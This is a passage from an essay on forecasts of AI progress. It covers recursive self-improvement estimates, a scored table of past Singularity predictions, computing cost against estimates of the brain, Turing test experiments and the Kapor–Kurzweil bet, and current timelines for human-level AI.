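At the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. The gain per point is also rising, according to Cunningham and colleagues, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. In METR's polls at Anthropic, staff using the best internal model said they were 12 times as productive as without AI, about double the figure from a few months earlier. A doubling would meet the 15 percent requirement if the model had gained fewer than about five points over those months. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and one person's speed can differ from the whole company's.

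Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes his case that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report has weakened the last point, at least for Anthropic, but not the argument about diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also make that argument. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more.

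Naam and METR could both be largely right, because a feedback loop too weak to run away can still double the pace of progress. Suppose every 1 percent improvement in algorithms improves AI researchers enough to produce another 0.6 percent, roughly what 9 percent per point implies. Later rounds add 0.36 percent, 0.22 percent and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 percent. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, but it still slows when computing and staff stop growing. If each round produced at least as much as the one before, the sum would have no limit.

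METR's finding therefore shows that the loop matters, but not whether it is strong enough to keep the pace rising. One year of data after October 2025 is too little to tell. More data may not settle the argument either. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that experts make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can read the same results as signs of acceleration or of a coming plateau.

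A feedback loop can also weaken as it speeds up. If AI makes one part of training very efficient, the parts it can't improve use most of the resources that training still needs. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Experiments still need computing, however quickly AI proposes them. Adding more AI agents may not help much either. Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents at once solves problems faster but brings rapidly diminishing gains on harder ones. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

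The acceleration could also stay confined to work that a computer can check, such as coding, mathematics and making AI training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. So far there is little sign of a general acceleration in the wider economy, where Nordhaus looked for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

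## Forecasts that can be checked in 2026

Von Foerster's and Stine's dates have passed, as have most early dates for a Singularity. Broderick recounts that Vinge told an audience in 1995 about enthusiasts who had formed a "2014 Club". Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020. The nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle expected machines that build things molecule by molecule between 2015 and 2020. Moravec thought that by 2010 human-sized robots about as clever as lizards would be doing simple chores.

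| Forecaster | Year made | Claim | Due date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | A self-improving superintelligence emerges on the internet | Before 1 May 2006 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1999 | Person-sized robots do household chores | 2010 | Missed, though small robot vacuum cleaners were on sale |
| 2014 Club | By 1995 | The Singularity | 13 May 2014 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money matches the brain's speed | 2019 | Missed by a factor of about 300 |
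| Yudkowsky | By 2001 | Superhuman AI | 2005–2020 | Missed |
| Drexler and Merkle | By 2001 | Molecular manufacturing | 2015–2020 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1998 | $1,000 buys the brain's computing power | 2020s | Roughly met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
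| Broderick | 2001 | The Spike | 2030–2050 | Open |

Every forecast of superhuman AI or a Singularity whose date has passed has failed. The best-known forecasters look better in the table mainly because they chose later dates. Broderick's prime-number forecast came true, but he made it only months in advance.

### What $1,000 of computing buys

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and could do 11 trillion, and concludes that the forecast was off by a factor of about 1,000. An iMac is a poor choice for the comparison, because graphics cards offered far more arithmetic for the money. In 2019, five of Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, at about $1,200 each, could together do about 70 trillion calculations per second, which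 is still nearly 300 times too slow to match Kurzweil's figure.

For a more recent check, take Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. By Nvidia's figures, it does about 105 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 3,352 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure assumes that half the numbers are zeros the card can skip. Without that shortcut it is 1,676 trillion. For each $1,000, that makes:

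32-bit: 105 × 10¹² / 1.999 = 5.2 × 10¹³ operations per second

4-bit: 1,676 × 10¹² / 1.999 = 8.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

The next table divides these figures by three estimates of the brain. Kurzweil's 2024 book uses 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec.

| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | $1,000 at 32 bits | $1,000 at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec 1998, Kurzweil 2024) | About half a brain | 8 brains |
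| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 1/19 of a brain | 84% of a brain |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil 2001) | 1/380 of a brain | 1/24 of a brain |

So $1,000 of computing is either eight times as fast as a brain or 380 times slower. The choice of precision changes the result by a factor of 16, and the choice of brain estimate changes it by a factor of 200.

Moravec's estimate fits the 32-bit figure best, because he counted the instructions of ordinary programs, and the card reaches its 4-bit speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate fits the 4-bit figure better, because he counted calculations that imitate the connections between neurons. Adjusted for inflation, Moravec's $1,000 of 1998 was worth about $1,950 in January 2025, almost the price of the whole card, so on this comparison his hardware arrived in the decade he predicted. Kurzweil's $1,000 of 2001 was worth about $1,790,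 which still buys only a thirteenth of the computing power he predicted. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the gap will close around 2031, eight years after the date his formula gave.

These results favor both men because they leave out the computer the card needs and assume a price of $1,999, when shops have often charged much more. At twice the price, every figure halves. The results also leave out memory. A program that stores a 4-bit number for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 50,000 gigabytes. The card has 32, so the program would fill more than 1,500 of them.

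### Armstrong's scoring of Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book made predictions on subjects from roads to warfare. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. Kurzweil had credited himself with 127 correct predictions out of 147 in one count and 102 out of 108 in another.

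Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers rating 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 24 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true and about two-thirds were false or weakly false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These five concerned lifelike virtual contact between people who are far apart.

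A good score is hard to define because some predictions are much easier than others. Kurzweil wrote that cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer rated the first part false and the second true, giving Kurzweil half credit for predicting that local roads would not change. Predictions that depend on the same trend also tend to succeed or fail together, so 105 statements amount to far fewer than 105 separate tests. Armstrong still thought 30 percent was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

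One reader who had graded Kurzweil's earlier predictions thought he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. As Kurzweil predicted, by 2020 people could use machine translation in conversation and neural networks were widely used, but the networks ran on silicon chips rather than the carbon nanotube lattices he expected. This is an odd result for a forecaster who relied so heavily on a hardware trend, though it is one reader's impression rather than a count.

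### The Turing test

In the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's criterion was whether judges would be wrong about a machine as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. Many accounts instead give a pass mark of fooling 30 percent of judges for five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those numbers come from a separate prediction Turing made in 1950 about machines of around the year 2000.

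Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of the Turing test at the University of California San Diego and reported their first results in 2025. Judges chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 students took part in the first experiment and 158 people recruited online took part in the second. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

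Judges chose the model over the person 73 percent of the time, so they would have been right that often if they had always reversed their choices. The score therefore doesn't show that they couldn't tell the two apart. The model fitted people's idea of a human better than the humans did. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that it won through humanlike mistakes rather than displays of knowledge. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats, judges chose GPT-5 over the person 59 percent of the time.

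Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave the model less help. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions and ran the test in Finnish, with games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Judges chose correctly in 17 games and incorrectly in 16, and were undecided in three. These 36 games are too few to rule out a long-run success rate of 60 percent for Finnish judges. Judges did worst when they took slang as a sign of a human and somewhat better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, so experienced judges might be harder to fool.

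### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, a 2014 post about the bet, the stake is $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, are much stricter than those of the experiments. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

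- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

Even a computer that nobody could tell from a person would sometimes fail the second condition by chance. It would have to rank in the upper half of four equally convincing candidates, though ties count in its favor.

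Kurzweil did not claim to have won the bet in 2014, when the organizers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. He posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle the bet either, because their longest chats lasted an eighth as long as the interviews it requires. Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025 the combined forecast of 525 people gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

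### Right dates for wrong reasons

If Kurzweil wins, his date will have been right even though he was wrong about both the software and the hardware. He expected programmers to get the software by copying the brain's design, but language models learned from text. He expected a $1,000 computer to match his estimate of the brain by 2023, but computers at that price fell well short. These errors offset each other, because computing got cheaper more slowly than he forecast, but companies spent far more on it than he had allowed for and did not have to wait for neuroscientists.

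As a smaller example, his list for 2019 included predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both were false in 2019 but came true for a time in 2020 because of a pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

A correct date is also weak evidence for a method when many people have guessed dates. Vinge's and Broderick's windows together cover every year from 2005 to 2050, so if superhuman AI arrives in any of those years, at least one of them can claim to have predicted it. To show that the method worked, a forecaster would also have to be right about the intermediate steps, such as the price of computing in a given year or the source of the software.

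By that standard, Moravec's hardware forecast is the best in the table, and forecasts based on hardware have generally done better than those based on expert impressions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Kurzweil's record alongside that of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. Neither Simon nor the Dartmouth group had measured how far they had to go, whereas Moravec had a rough estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain, which gave him a reason to expect a longer wait.

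However, the comparison overstates the case for hardware in two ways. First, Moravec's successful forecast was about computers, and his $1,000 machine did not become intelligent by reaching the threshold. Second, his failed forecasts from the 1970s are easy to leave out because they assumed crash programs that nobody funded. Armstrong and Sotala would call such a forecast a "plan", which claims only that something will work if somebody decides to do it. Armstrong notes that formal models usually predict better than experts do, but that an expert still has to choose the model for something as new as AI.

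### Current dates for human-level AI

Forecasters now give dates for human-level AI from the late 2020s to the next century, depending partly on how they define it. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Their central estimate for when a machine would pass a long Turing test, with informed judges trying to expose it, was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

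AI researchers have been more cautious. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so one year of progress in AI brought the date 13 years closer. Both surveys predate the systems that now do much of the programming at AI companies. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked about every occupation instead of every task gave a date of 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so most of that 69-year difference must come from the wording of the question.
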